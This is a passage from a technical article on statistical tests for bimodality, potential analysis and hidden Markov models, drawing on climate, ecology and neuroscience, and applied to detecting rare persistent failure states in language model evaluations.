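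These detection rates understate the dip test's performance, because Freeman and Dale counted every mixture as bimodal. By Robertson and Fryer's conditions, 23 of the 80 unskewed combinations of distance and share have only one peak, so a perfect test for two peaks would have detected 71% of all 80. The table compares the distance at which a second peak first appears with the distances at which two of the measures detected it, for 2,000 observations without skew.

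| Share of smaller group | Second peak exists beyond | Coefficient detects it from about | Dip test detects it from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 SD | 6 SD | 7 SD |
| 10% | 3.3 SD | 4 to 6 SD | 5 SD |
| 25% | 2.8 SD | 4 SD | 4 SD |
| 50% | 2.0 SD | 4 SD | 3 SD |

Freeman and Dale recommended the dip test. Shah and colleagues used simulation to set every test's critical values so that all had a false-alarm rate near 5%, and then preferred Silverman's test. So much of the apparent difference between tests depends on how they are calibrated. For rare misbehaviour, the first row of the table matters most, and neither measure performs well there.

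Pfister and colleagues, including Freeman and Dale, also corrected the code printed with the earlier article. The original code used a standard function that returns ordinary kurtosis, but the formula needs excess kurtosis. This mistake lowers the score of a large uniform sample from 0.56 to 0.21, so a researcher could miss even clear cases of bimodality.

### A standardised dip

Because the dip shrinks as samples grow, raw values from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, propose

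Z = (D − μ_n)/σ_n,

where μ_n and σ_n are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in uniform samples of size n. They estimated both from 20,000 simulated samples at each of 183 sizes and suggest a single threshold of 1.85. On 88,528 distributions of YouTube users' political leanings, this rule agreed with the ordinary dip test 99.9% of the time.

Z-Dip is convenient for screening many behaviours at once, but its score, Z, depends on sample size as well as on how bimodal the distribution is. If the distribution really has two peaks, Z grows in proportion to √n. In the team's simulations, the average Z for the same strongly two-peaked distribution was 7.5 with 20 to 50 observations and 87 with more than 1,000.

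Very large samples also make trivial second peaks significant. Di Martino and colleagues give an example of two similar distributions with a tiny extra bump, in which the test finds one peak with 1,000 observations and two with 100,000. They recommend averaging Z over random subsamples of, for example, 100 observations. This works poorly for rare failures. With 100 observations, the dip must exceed about 0.05 to be significant, but model B's dip is at most 0.02, so subsampling would hide its bad prompts no matter how many prompts an evaluator tested. *Switch-like Gene Expression Modulates Disease Susceptibility* requires a dip of at least 0.05 to reduce false positives, which also excludes any second group smaller than 10%.

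### Pass/fail marks and five-level scores

None of these tests makes sense on raw pass/fail marks. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has a kurtosis equal to its squared skewness plus one, so its bimodality coefficient is 1 at any failure rate, apart from small-sample corrections. At a rate of 2%, both the numerator and the denominator are 48. Applied to the marks, the coefficient would show perfect bimodality even in model A, which has neither groups nor states.

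The dip test fails in a different way, because on pass/fail marks it measures only how common failures are. The dip is half the share of the rarer mark, and Mächler notes that it is largest, at 0.25, when half the values are 0 and half are 1. With 1,000 marks, the result becomes significant when the failure rate passes about 3.3%.

Scores on a scale from 1 to 5 cause a similar problem. Suppose a grader gives the five scores to 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of outputs. This distribution has one peak, but its dip is 0.1 because the cumulative curve rises in large jumps. About 30 outputs would be enough for the dip test to reject a single peak.

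Researchers often add random noise to spread each score over the gap to the next. *Testing frameworks for personalizing bipolar disorder* (Cochran, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) did this with mood scores from 178 patients. Its dip tests, combined across patients, gave no evidence of more than one stable mood. The test for each patient had little power because patients completed a survey only every two months, for four years or more, although combining the tests helped.

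Adding noise does not correct the scores of a grader that uses the levels unevenly. Suppose the true severity of outputs follows a normal distribution, and the grader divides its five levels at −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1 standard deviations. The middle level is narrow, so the five scores receive 16%, 26%, 16%, 26% and 16% of outputs. The scores peak at 2 and 4, although severity has only one peak, and both peaks remain after adding noise. An evaluator can check for this by having people or a second grader score the same outputs on a continuous scale. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* compared the two kinds of scale using people's ratings of their own experience. After adding noise, it classed 4.9% of distributions as bimodal on the coarse scale and 7.5% on the continuous one, a difference that could be due to chance. Coarse scales therefore do not always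 add peaks, and they can also hide them.

### Rates blurred by sampling

Failure rates per prompt avoid the problem with pass/fail marks, but each rate is an estimate, and its sampling error makes any real groups harder to tell apart. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the prompt's true failure rate and k is the number of samples per prompt.

Suppose half the prompts have a true failure rate of 0.2 and half a rate of 0.4. With k samples per prompt, the estimated rates have standard deviations of 0.40/√k and 0.49/√k, or about 0.445/√k on average. For the groups to be two standard deviations apart, √k must be at least 4.45, so each prompt needs about 20 samples before two humps can appear. Even then, an equal mixture of the two binomial distributions has a single peak, at 4 failures out of 20. With 30 samples, a shallow second hump appears at 11 failures.

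A shallow hump is also hard to detect. Two equal normal groups have a dip statistic of about 0.016 if their means are three standard deviations apart, 0.046 at four and 0.073 at five. Setting each value equal to the critical value, 0.52/√n, and solving for n gives the approximate number of prompts above which the dip test detects the two modes more than half the time.

| Distance between groups | Samples per prompt | Prompts | Total responses |
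|---|---|---|---|
| 3 SD | 45 | 1,100 | 50,000 |
| 4 SD | 80 | 130 | 10,000 |
| 5 SD | 125 | 50 | 6,300 |

In an example from the manual for Mächler's software, *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the dip test is usually not significant for 100 observations from two equal groups three standard deviations apart, which is consistent with the first row.

Taking more samples of each prompt can save a lot of work when the aim is to find two groups rather than estimate an average rate. The table assumes that all prompts in a group share the same rate. If their true rates vary, extra samples eventually stop making the peaks narrower. Detecting a small bad group also takes far more prompts than detecting an equal split.

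### Probabilities and log-odds

Researchers sometimes analyse log-odds, y = log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rates themselves, because this spreads out values near 0 and 1. The change of scale can alter the number of peaks. If f(p) is the density of the rates, the density of the log-odds is

g(y) = f(p) · p(1 − p),

and the extra factor lowers the density near both ends.

A beta distribution with α = β = 0.5 is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1, but its log-odds have a single peak, at a rate of 50%. The log-odds of every U-shaped beta distribution have a single peak, because converting a rate p to log-odds multiplies the density by p(1 − p), which raises the exponents from α − 1 and β − 1 to α and β. Conversely, log-odds that follow a normal distribution centred on zero have one peak, but the corresponding rates have two if the standard deviation exceeds √2, or about 1.41.

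Two peaks that appear on only one of these scales are therefore not evidence of two separate kinds of prompt. A range of rates with no prompts in it is stronger evidence, because it stays empty on either scale. Model B has such a gap between zero and 50%. An evaluator should choose the scale before looking at the data, because trying both makes a second peak more likely to appear by chance.

Prompts with no failures cause a further difficulty, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to every count. With 50 samples per prompt, the log-odds are then −4.6 for zero failures, −3.5 for one and −3.0 for two. The gap between zero and one failure is about twice as wide as the gap between one and two, so the prompts without failures form a separate peak at the bottom of the scale, even if their true failure rates merge smoothly into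 those of the other prompts.

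## Potential analysis: reading states from a distribution

A test for modes estimates how many peaks a distribution has. Potential analysis converts the same distribution into a landscape like that of the double well, where peaks become valleys and the gaps between them become hills. The landscape is meant to show how many states a system has, which is deepest and how high the barriers between them are. Climate scientists developed the method for temperature records, and ecologists adopted it for forests, gut bacteria and the simulated lake of Dakos and colleagues. The conversion is valid only under conditions that many data sets violate.

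### From a density to a number of states

Suppose a system follows dz = −U′(z) dt + σ dW, the equation of the particle in two valleys, for so long that the density p(z) of its values stops changing. The downhill pull and the random spreading then balance at every point:

U′(z) p(z) + (σ²/2) p′(z) = 0.

Dividing by p(z) and integrating gives

U(z) = −(σ²/2) log p(z) + constant.

Livina, Kwasniok and Lenton (2010), in *Potential analysis reveals changing number of climate states*, built an algorithm on this formula, which their discussion paper of 2009 describes in full:

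1. Take a window of the record and estimate p with a smoothed histogram.
2. Fit polynomials of order 2, 4, 6 and so on to −log p, giving more weight to common values.
3. Stop when the coefficient of the highest power turns negative. Such a curve falls away at both ends, so the system would run off to infinity. Keep the previous polynomial.
4. Count the inflection points I, where the curve changes between bending upwards and bending downwards. The number of states is S = 1 + I/2.
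5. Slide the window along the record, and repeat with windows of other lengths.

For the double well U = z⁴ − 2z², the second derivative 12z² − 4 changes sign at z = ±0.58. The potential therefore has two inflection points, which indicate two states.

Counting states does not require the noise level σ, which only scales the potential vertically. Calculating barrier heights does require σ, which cannot be estimated from the density alone. *A recent tipping point in the Arctic sea-ice cover* (2012) estimates it separately by filtering the noise out of the series. Errors also accumulate during the analysis, and *Forecasting the underlying potential governing the time series of a dynamical system* (2012) lists biases from the smoothing, the logarithm, the noise estimate and the polynomial fit. It works with the density itself to reduce them.

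### States without valleys

The formula for S also counts places where the landscape flattens without forming a valley. Adding a tilt to the double well gives U = z⁴ − 2z² + cz, which loses its second valley once c exceeds 1.54. At c = 2, the slope falls to a local minimum of 0.46 near z = 0.58, so a particle there drifts slowly down towards the only valley. The tilt doesn't change the second derivative, so the curve still has two inflection points and the formula gives S = 2.

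Livina and colleagues chose this definition because earlier work had found such flattened potentials in ice-core records, and because a change in the number of states shows up sooner in inflection points than in valleys. A later paper, *Changing climate states and stability* (Livina, Kwasniok and colleagues, 2011), describes a second state of this kind, "highly degenerate (unstable)", in European temperatures of the late eighteenth century.

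A flattening in the potential appears in the distribution as a shoulder, which the dip test treats as part of a single peak, so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For a language model, a shoulder would mean that bad behaviour fades slowly, whereas a valley would mean that it persists until something ends it. Most ecologists count only valleys as states. Evaluators who report a number of states should say which definition they used.

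### How much data the method needs

Livina and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated systems with one, two, three and four valleys. They took 3,000 points from each at σ = 1.5 and joined them into one record of 12,000 points. Short windows sometimes gave the wrong number of states, but windows of about 400 points, or 20 time units, were generally reliable. The mean dwell time was about 2.8 units, so these windows covered roughly seven dwell times. The algorithm detected changes in the number of valleys after a delay of 40% to 50% of the window length, or somewhat longer when the number rose from three to four.

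Rare states need much longer records. A record of seven dwell times in an even double well includes three or four visits to each valley. If a language model's bad state lasts 20 responses on average and takes up 4% of a run, the model enters it about once in 500 responses, so a single run needs 1,500 to 2,000 responses to include three or four visits. With a record that long, the algorithm would detect the loss or gain of a state only 600 to 1,000 responses after it happened.

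In *An independent test of methods of detecting system states and bifurcations*, Livina, Ditlevsen and Lenton (2012) ran a blind trial in which Ditlevsen generated nine series and the other two analysed them without knowing how he had made them. They identified the number of states correctly in most cases. In some series, though, a regular oscillation within each valley looked like a third valley when the window was long. In another, the system stayed in one valley for so long that the first half of the record appeared to have a single state.

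One series came from a double-well system, with random measurement error added to each value. The analysts recognised the two wells but could not find a model that reproduced the series. A noisy grader might similarly leave the number of states visible but distort the barrier and the dwell times. The trial also confirmed that the method cannot forecast jumps caused by noise alone, because the potential is the same before and after them.

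### The lost warm state of the ice age

Livina and colleagues applied the algorithm to two Greenland ice cores drilled 325 km apart. Each record had one oxygen isotope ratio, which indicates past temperature, for every 20 years of the past 60,000. From 60,000 to 25,000 years ago the algorithm mostly found two states. This fits the usual view of the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, abrupt warmings in which Greenland's climate switched from a cold state to a warmer one and later back.

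The number of states then fell to one. The algorithm detected the change between 27,000 and 20,000 years ago, depending on window length, and the delay implies that it happened earlier. The 2010 version found the same drop in Greenland calcium data. Livina and colleagues concluded that the warm state had lost its stability before the coldest part of the ice age. Warm events still occurred about 29,000, 28,000 and 23,000 years ago, but on this reading the climate was bound to return to the cold state after each one. The 2011 study found that the warm state first became less stable and then vanished around 25,000 years ago.

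The events recurred every 2,800 years on average, so even the longest window, 20,000 years, contained only about seven. Livina and colleagues describe this as just enough. The drop to one state is the better supported part of the result because it appeared in both cores and over a range of window lengths.

The count of up to four states at the end of the ice age is less secure. The four plausibly correspond to successive stages of the thaw, each of which occurred once as the ice sheets shrank. A window that spans a lasting change contains values from before and after it, and the algorithm counts both as states even if the system could never return to the earlier one.

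### Many sites in place of a long record

Few ecosystems have records as long as the one in Greenland's ice, so ecologists often measure many sites once and use the spread across sites in place of the values that one site would pass through over time. This space-for-time substitution assumes that the sites differ mainly in their history, not in lasting conditions such as soil.

Hirota, Holmgren and colleagues (2011), in *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions*, used satellite estimates of tree cover for square-kilometre blocks of Africa, Australia and South America. They grouped the blocks by annual rainfall and calculated a potential for each level. They found three valleys: a treeless state, savanna with about 20% tree cover and forest with about 80%. Cover near 5% or 60% was rare. As rainfall increased, the savanna and forest valleys stayed at nearly the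 same tree cover, but the share of blocks in each changed. Fire could explain the gap at 60%, because grass fires keep savanna open while a closed canopy shades out the grass. In the same issue of *Science*, Staver, Archibald and Levin reported in *The Global Extent and Determinants of Savanna and Forest* (2011) that tree cover has two peaks where rainfall is between 1,000 and 2,500 mm and seasonality is mild, and that only fire distinguishes savanna from forest there.

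Both papers used the same satellite product, which converts satellite readings into percentages of tree cover using a regression tree, a model that sorts inputs into groups and predicts a value for each. Hanan and colleagues objected in 2014 that this procedure can create gaps even where real tree cover varies smoothly. Staver and Hansen replied in *Analysis of stable states in global savannas* (2015) that Hanan's simulated regression tree had 9 nodes while the real one had 109, and that the product's measured errors did not account for the gap between low and high cover. But they also found that the data cannot support claims about separate peaks below roughly 20% to 30% cover, which undermines the 5% boundary between treeless land and savanna.

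Gerard, Hooftman and colleagues (2017), in *MODIS VCF should not be used to detect discontinuities in tree cover*, found another fault one step earlier. The product's makers trained the regression tree on 30-metre pixels that they had sorted into four classes, assigned values of 0%, 25%, 50% and 80%, and then averaged over larger blocks. Every pixel with more than 60% cover counted as 80%, so a block of such pixels scored 80% whether its true average was 65% or 95%. In simulations this produced gaps at 8–18%, 33–45% and 55–75% cover, and the last range includes the gap between savanna and forest. In Zambia, a map made without the four classes reproduced the continuous range of tree cover in independent data, while the standard product had too few values near 10% and 40%. These results show that the procedure can create gaps, but not how much of the worldwide gap at 60% it explains.

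An evaluator can make the same mistake by having a grader assign each response one of four severity levels and then averaging the levels over a run. If severity changes gradually, the averages tend to bunch around the four levels.

### Differences that look like history

Even perfect measurements would not justify using differences between sites to infer how a single site changes over time. *Reassessing the alternative ecosystem states proposition in the African savanna-forest domain* (Higgins, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulation in which soil moisture alone determines whether a site is forest or savanna. Moisture rises with rainfall and is higher in valleys than on hills. At intermediate rainfall, a researcher who knows only the rainfall finds both forest and savanna, and may conclude that a site's state depends on its history. Once the researcher adds each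 site's position on the slope, the predictions are perfect and no alternative states remain.

Higgins and colleagues also compared six maps of where in Africa both states might be possible, and found that the maps contradicted one another. They consider the theory of alternative states sound but the evidence so far unconvincing. *Fire, environmental and anthropogenic controls on pantropical tree cover* found that each driver it tested had at most a negligible effect on the two-peaked shape, and suggests random fluctuation, biased observations or soils as more likely causes.

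Zwaan, Staal and colleagues (2026), in *Topography is a Major Determinant of Forest–Savanna Distributions in Mosaic Landscapes*, looked for the effect of hills and valleys in real data from 10,618 squares in Central Africa, each about 10 km wide and containing both forest and savanna. Models that used only terrain predicted whether a given spot was forest or savanna with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. This may overstate the role of terrain, because the test points came from the same squares as the training points, and height relative to the surrounding 5 km could partly serve as a map coordinate. Still, lasting differences between sites seem to explain much of a pattern that others had attributed to history.

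In *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey data*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a procedure for researchers who have only a single survey. It covers sampling, the choice of variable to represent the state, the environmental factors to record, statistical evidence, drivers and mechanisms. They still regard controlled experiments as the gold standard, but these take a long time because ecosystems respond slowly. Experiments on language models are much faster. An evaluator can start some runs with a history of good responses and others with a history of bad ones, continue both with identical prompts, and see whether the difference persists.

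### People in place of time

Lahti, Salojärvi and colleagues (2014), in *Tipping elements in the human intestinal ecosystem*, applied potential analysis to gut bacteria, using data from 1,006 adults instead of a long record. To check whether a second valley depended on who happened to be in the sample, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the adults and required more than one valley in at least 90 of them. Six groups of bacteria met this standard in the full data and in at least one of two subsets. Lahti's software documentation, *Bimodality Analysis*, describes the resulting score as the fraction of bootstrap samples with multiple modes.

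The bootstrap behind that score resamples the data as they are, whereas Silverman's test, described in the previous section, draws its comparison samples from a distribution with one peak. The score is therefore not a p-value, and a score of 90% does not mean a false-alarm rate of 10%. Resampling also cannot reveal a bias that affects the whole data set.

The results also depend on the analyst's settings. Lahti and colleagues smoothed 20% less than the standard rule recommends, to make the method more sensitive, and ignored very shallow valleys. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* chose its setting for filtering out weak peaks partly because it gave thresholds closest to published ones, so agreement with those thresholds is weak evidence that its own are right.

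Lahti and colleagues noted that two peaks in a distribution are only indirect evidence of two stable states. They therefore examined 78 people with repeated samples and found larger changes in those whose bacteria were at intermediate levels. An unstable state between two stable ones would produce this pattern, but so would noise that is strongest at intermediate levels.

Ross, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing community dynamics from limited observations*, tested that alternative by estimating the pull and the noise separately at each level. They used two to six closely spaced samples from each of 39 people. Only four of 62 groups of bacteria appeared to have two stable states. Three groups from the earlier list, including *Dialister*, had two peaks but apparently only one stable state. In simulations with two real states, the method detected both 71% to 89% of the time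 from 50 two-point series, provided the interval between the points was suitable.

### Two valleys from a model that never switches

Pooling prompts is analogous to substituting space for time, and it can go wrong, as it does for model B, where 4% of prompts are bad. If an evaluator takes 50 samples of each prompt and smooths the measured rates with a normal curve of width 0.05, the density is about 7.7 at a rate of 0, 0.0015 at 0.22 and 0.18 at 0.5. The formula for U then gives a landscape with a deep valley at 0, a hill at 0.22 and a shallower valley at 0.5.

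No prompt ever changes its rate, but putting the height of the hill into Kramers' formula would suggest a bad state from which the model eventually escapes. The formula's factor exp(2ΔU/σ²) equals the density in the valley divided by the density on the hilltop, which is about 125 for the bad valley. The barrier also depends on the evaluator's choices, and doubling the smoothing width to 0.1 reduces the factor to about 2 for the same model.

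### Conditions for using it on model outputs

The first requirement is a continuous score, because pass/fail marks would give two valleys in the potential at any failure rate. The log-probability of one particular output would work, as would a finely graded severity score.

The noise must also have the same strength at every value of the score, which is often not true of probabilities. If the noise in the log-odds is constant, the same random change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 0 or 1. Log-odds with a single peak can therefore give probabilities with two peaks, and an evaluator using potential analysis would infer two states where there is one. Log-odds are usually the safer scale, but on either scale the evaluator should check whether the typical step between successive responses depends on the current value.

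The process must be stationary, meaning its landscape stays the same throughout the window. Long runs of a language model may not be stationary, because the context grows and users change the subject. The analysis would then count a single lasting rise in the failure rate as two states, like the stages of the thaw in the ice cores.

Finally, the scores must come in order, from successive responses in the same run, because only the order can show whether the model moves between the valleys. The algorithm doesn't use the order within a window, so shuffling the scores there would give the same potential. Many short runs may be enough if the steps are small. Ross and colleagues define a time scale as the squared range of the scores divided by the mean squared change per unit of time, and recommend intervals between 1% and 10% of it. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the mean squared change per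 response is 0.02, the time scale is 50 responses, so an interval of one response is 2% of it, which is suitable. If the mean squared change is 0.2, the time scale is 5 responses, so one response is 20% of it, which is too coarse.

Their method also assumes that all the short series follow the same dynamics, and it can report two states even when no series switches between them. If each run used a different prompt from model B, the scores would stay near either zero or 50%, and the method could report these fixed differences as two stable states. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving every run the same sequence of prompts and reporting how many runs crossed from one valley to the other.

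## How long a model stays in a state and how often it switches

Potential analysis does not use the order of the responses, but dwell times and switching rates depend on that order. If 40 of a run's 1,000 responses come from the bad state, they may form four stays of ten responses or 40 stays of one.

### A bad state that ends

In the opening section, a bad run of model C stayed bad throughout. Now let its state change during a run, so that the bad state lasts 10 responses on average and the good state 240. As before, the model fails half the time in the bad state and never in the good one. If the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the model has been there, the two switching probabilities are

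b = 1/10 = 0.1 per response in the bad state,

g = 1/240 ≈ 0.0042 per response in the good state.

Over a long record, the model enters the bad state about as often as it leaves it. If π is the share of time it spends in the bad state, then πb = (1 − π)g, which gives π = g/(g + b) = 0.04. The average failure rate is still 2%. A stretch of 1,000 responses contains about four bad episodes and eight switches.

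After a response in the bad state, the next is also in the bad state with probability 0.9. After one in the good state, the probability is 0.0042. The difference between these is the correlation between successive states:

λ = 1 − b − g ≈ 0.896.

For states k responses apart, the correlation is λ^k, or about 0.33 at a distance of 10 and 0.11 at 20. Because of this correlation, the variance of the estimated share of bad time grows by the factor

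(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) ≈ 18.

About 18 successive responses carry as much information about the share of responses produced in a given state as one independent response (a design effect of about 18), even if the evaluator can see the state directly. A run of 1,000 responses is equivalent to about 55 independent ones, so the standard error for a share of 4% is 2.6 percentage points. The design effect for the failure rate is smaller, about 9, because failures are partly random within each episode.

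Dwell times that follow this rule have a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean. If bad episodes last 10 responses on average, the standard deviation is 9.5. The average length of 100 complete bad episodes therefore has a standard error of 0.95, just under 10% of the mean. One bad episode and one good episode together take 250 responses on average, so 100 bad episodes take about 25,000. The table compares three models that all spend 4% of their time in the bad state and fail in 2% of responses.

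| Mean bad stay | Mean good stay | Correlation of successive states | Responses worth one independent response | Responses for 100 bad episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 0.48 | 3 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 240 | 0.90 | 18 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 0.99 | 191 | 250,000 |

The 25,000 responses can come from many runs, but short runs may understate the failure rate of long tasks. If every run starts in the good state, a run of 20 responses spends on average only 2.3% of its time in the bad state, and its failure rate is 1.1% instead of 2%.

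The doubles from the opening section provide a simple check for switching. In the new model C, the probability that two responses k apart in the same run both fail is 0.0004 + 0.0096λ^k. It falls from 0.009 for adjacent responses to 0.0015 at a distance of 20, and is close to the chance level of 0.0004 at 50. In the original model C, it is 0.01 at every distance within a run. If the prompts come in random order, a decline with distance therefore indicates a temporary state rather than a run that is bad throughout. If difficult prompts come in blocks, fixed differences between prompts can produce the same decline.

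### Inferring a state from pass/fail marks

An evaluator usually sees only the marks, which are a poor guide to how long an episode lasts. In the new model C, runs of consecutive failures average 1.8 responses, while bad episodes average 10. About 9% of bad episodes contain no failures.

A hidden Markov model estimates the states behind such a record. Its switching probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another, and its emission probabilities give the chance of each mark or score in each state. For model C, the emission probability of a failure is 0.5 in the bad state and zero in the good one.

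1. Go forward through the record. Before each response, use the switching probabilities to predict the state. After it, use Bayes' rule to update the prediction with the emission probability of the observed mark.
2. Go backward through the record in the same way, so that later marks also inform the estimate of each earlier state.
3. Fit the model. Start from guessed probabilities, use the first two steps to calculate the expected time in each state and the expected number of exits, and divide exits by time to get new switching probabilities. Update the emission probabilities too, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
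4. Decode the record by finding the single most probable sequence of states, usually with the Viterbi algorithm.

In model C, a failure means that the model is in the bad state. The forward estimate of the probability that it is still in that state falls to 82% after one pass, 58% after two consecutive passes and 10% after five. If a second failure follows three passes, the backward step raises the estimate for the middle pass from 58% to 99%, because the model probably never left the bad state. A live monitor can use only the forward estimate, because the backward step needs later responses.

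Using the order of the observations can help a lot when each one carries little information. Li, Geirnaert and colleagues (2026), in *A hidden Markov model for unsupervised EEG-based tracking of auditory attention*, used brain recordings to track whether 30 adults were attending to a voice. A score based on one second of recording hardly distinguished attention from inattention, reaching 0.547 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they applied a two-state hidden Markov model to the same scores, this rose to 0.832. They set the model's switching probability themselves to reflect how long attention usually lasts, which is reasonable for tracking, but any dwell times estimated from the result would partly reflect that choice.

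The standard model also assumes that each observation is independent of the others once the state is known. Language model runs can violate this assumption because earlier responses stay in the context and some prompts are harder than others. An evaluator can let the emission probability depend on the prompt as well as the state, using failure rates from fresh runs of each prompt.

### Dwell times that are not geometric

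An ordinary hidden Markov model gives each state a constant chance of ending after each response, so the most common stay is always a single response. If that chance is 0.1 for the bad state (b = 0.1), 10% of bad episodes last one response and 12% last more than 20. In a language model, the chance of ending could fall or rise during a stay. The repetition loops that Farid measured became harder to leave during their early cycles. A bad state that depends on a passage in the context might end after a nearly fixed number of responses, when the software drops that passage.

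A semi-Markov model allows any distribution of dwell times. Let d(r) be the probability that a stay lasts exactly r responses. The chance that it ends after response r, given that it has lasted that long, is

h(r) = d(r) / [d(r) + d(r + 1) + …].

Here h is the probability that a stay ends at a given response if it has lasted until then. If stays of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 responses are equally likely, h is zero up to response 7, then 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 at responses 8 to 12. If stay lengths follow a geometric distribution, h is the same at every response.

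In *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series*, Hoover, Kashlak and Heo (2026) fit hidden semi-Markov models by an established method that replaces each state with a chain of copies, one for each consecutive response in that state. From copy r, the model leaves the state with probability h(r) and otherwise moves to the next copy. All copies of a state have the same emission probabilities, so the standard algorithms for hidden Markov models still work.

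Their simulations show that the geometric assumption can distort both the estimated stays and the decoded states. In one set, three states had minimum stays of 3, 2 and 4 steps and true mean stays of 4, 4 and 5. When the observations from different states overlapped heavily, the ordinary model estimated mean stays of 3.25, 2.96 and 3.68. More data could not remove this error, because the model cannot represent a minimum stay. A semi-Markov model of the right family estimated every mean to within 0.09. It also raised the agreement between decoded and true states from 0.52 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the states were easy to tell apart, agreement was above 0.99 for both models.

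Model C resembles the difficult case, since half the responses in its bad state look normal. But a fully flexible dwell-time distribution doesn't always help. In Hoover and colleagues' simulations, it gave erratic results when the states overlapped and the true dwell times varied widely.

They also analysed one night of brain recordings from a child, divided into 30-second segments. A sleep technician had identified 71 stays in sleep stages. The researchers varied how much weight the recordings had relative to the switching model. As they lowered that weight, the number of stays from the ordinary model fell from 101 to 49 and then to 24, while the semi-Markov model gave 95, 66 and 55. The semi-Markov model was less sensitive to the setting, but the number of switches from either model depends on the analyst's choices. Stays in the lightest stage of sleep averaged 2.7 segments according to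 the technician. The ordinary model gave means between 15 and 48 segments for that stage, and a semi-Markov fit gave 6.7, still more than twice the technician's figure.

### Unfinished and missed episodes

A run often ends before the current episode does. Leaving out unfinished episodes makes the estimated mean length too low, because long episodes are the most likely to be cut off. In runs of 20 responses from the new model C, the bad episodes that both begin and end within the run average 5 responses, while the true mean is 10.

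The remedy is to count an unfinished episode as one that lasted at least as long as observed. Hoover and colleagues do this for the last stay in a record by using the probability of a stay of at least r steps instead of exactly r. If the chance of leaving is constant, the estimated mean stay is the number of bad-state responses that have a successor in the same run, divided by the number of exits. In 2,000 runs of 20 responses, there would be about 1,520 such responses and 152 exits, which gives the correct mean of 10. But runs of 20 responses provide no information beyond response 20, so any claim about longer stays depends on the assumed distribution.

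Incident reports have the opposite bias, because a user who encounters the bad state at a random moment is more likely to be in a long episode than a short one. In model C, bad-state episodes last 10 responses on average, but the episode containing a randomly chosen bad-state response lasts 19 on average.

Sparse sampling also makes switches look rarer and bad episodes look longer than they are. An evaluator who checks the state of model C at every twentieth response misses 56% of bad episodes, and some of the others are so close together that they appear to be one. The evaluator then counts 3.4 switches per 1,000 responses instead of 8, and bad episodes appear to last 23 responses on average instead of 10.

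Biophysicists developed corrections for missed episodes in recordings of single ion channels, the pores in cell membranes that open and close. Their equipment cannot detect very short episodes, so when it misses a brief closure, two openings look like one long opening. The corrections predict the record that a proposed switching model would produce with the short episodes missing, and fit that prediction to the actual record.

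The correction is easy for two states with constant switching probabilities, sampled at regular intervals. In model C, the correlation between successive checks 20 responses apart is 0.11. Its twentieth root is 0.896, which is the value of λ for neighbouring responses. Since model C spends 4% of its time in the bad state, b = 0.96 × (1 − 0.896) = 0.1. At intervals of 50 responses, the correlation is only 0.004, which is too close to zero to measure in practice. No correction can recover dwell times much shorter than the sampling interval without strong assumptions.

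### False states from overfitting

A hidden Markov model can fit states that don't exist. The single-rate model A sometimes produces two failures in a row by chance, and a two-state hidden Markov model can fit such a pair as a short bad episode. As with mixtures, an evaluator can use a parametric bootstrap to test whether the data justify the extra state.

Two models can fit the same data about equally well but give different estimates of how often the state changes. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (Ragu and Jonelagadda, 2026) analysed transcripts of 57 mock medical consultations, with each utterance scored for how positive and how intense it was. With an ordinary hidden Markov model, each stay in a state lasted 3.04 utterances on average, and the state changed 21.11 times per consultation. With a version whose prior favours staying in the same state,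 the average stay was 9.66 utterances and there were 5.33 changes. The ordinary model had a slightly higher average log-likelihood, 45.61 compared with 44.19.

Ragu and Jonelagadda conclude that the ordinary model splits real emotional phases into too many pieces. This is plausible, since 56% of its stays in a state lasted a single utterance. The second model's stays were longer, but partly because its prior favours long stays. The second model also agreed better with labels from GPT-5.4, but the prompt for those labels asked only for changes big enough to alter a clinician's approach, which favours long stays too. The second model's switching rate also depended on its input, with 5.33 changes per consultation from text, 4.00 from tone of voice and 8.05 from both together.

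As precautions, evaluators can fit the model to some runs and test its predictions on others, start the fitting from many guesses, and report how the switching rate varies with the prior. They can also refit the model to shuffled copies of each run. If the model fits the real order no better than the shuffled ones, the runs contain no evidence of lasting states.

### A switching model of reasoning

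Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a switching model to the internal activity of language models as they reasoned step by step. They recorded this activity in eight models at the end of each sentence, which gave about 9,800 reasoning traces with 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. They reduced each record to 40 dimensions, which kept about half the variance.

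A single linear rule predicted part of each step, but its errors formed several clusters. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore fitted a model with four states, each with its own linear rule and noise, and a table of probabilities for switching between them. On held-out data, this model explained 74% of the variance in the next step, compared with 58% for a one-state version in the same 40 dimensions. They interpreted the states as phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem, composing an answer or being stuck in a failure loop.

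The better prediction supports the use of more than one rule, but not necessarily switching within a trace. The traces averaged only about four steps each, too few to show a model entering a state, leaving it and returning. Pooling eight models and several kinds of task could also create clusters without any switching. A version trained on Llama 2 70B explained 73% of the variance for that model but only 48% for Mistral 7B on the same task, so the models differ. The study doesn't report switching probabilities or dwell times. These would be hard to interpret because the researchers discarded steps in which the internal activity changed little, and a model may be staying in its state during those steps.

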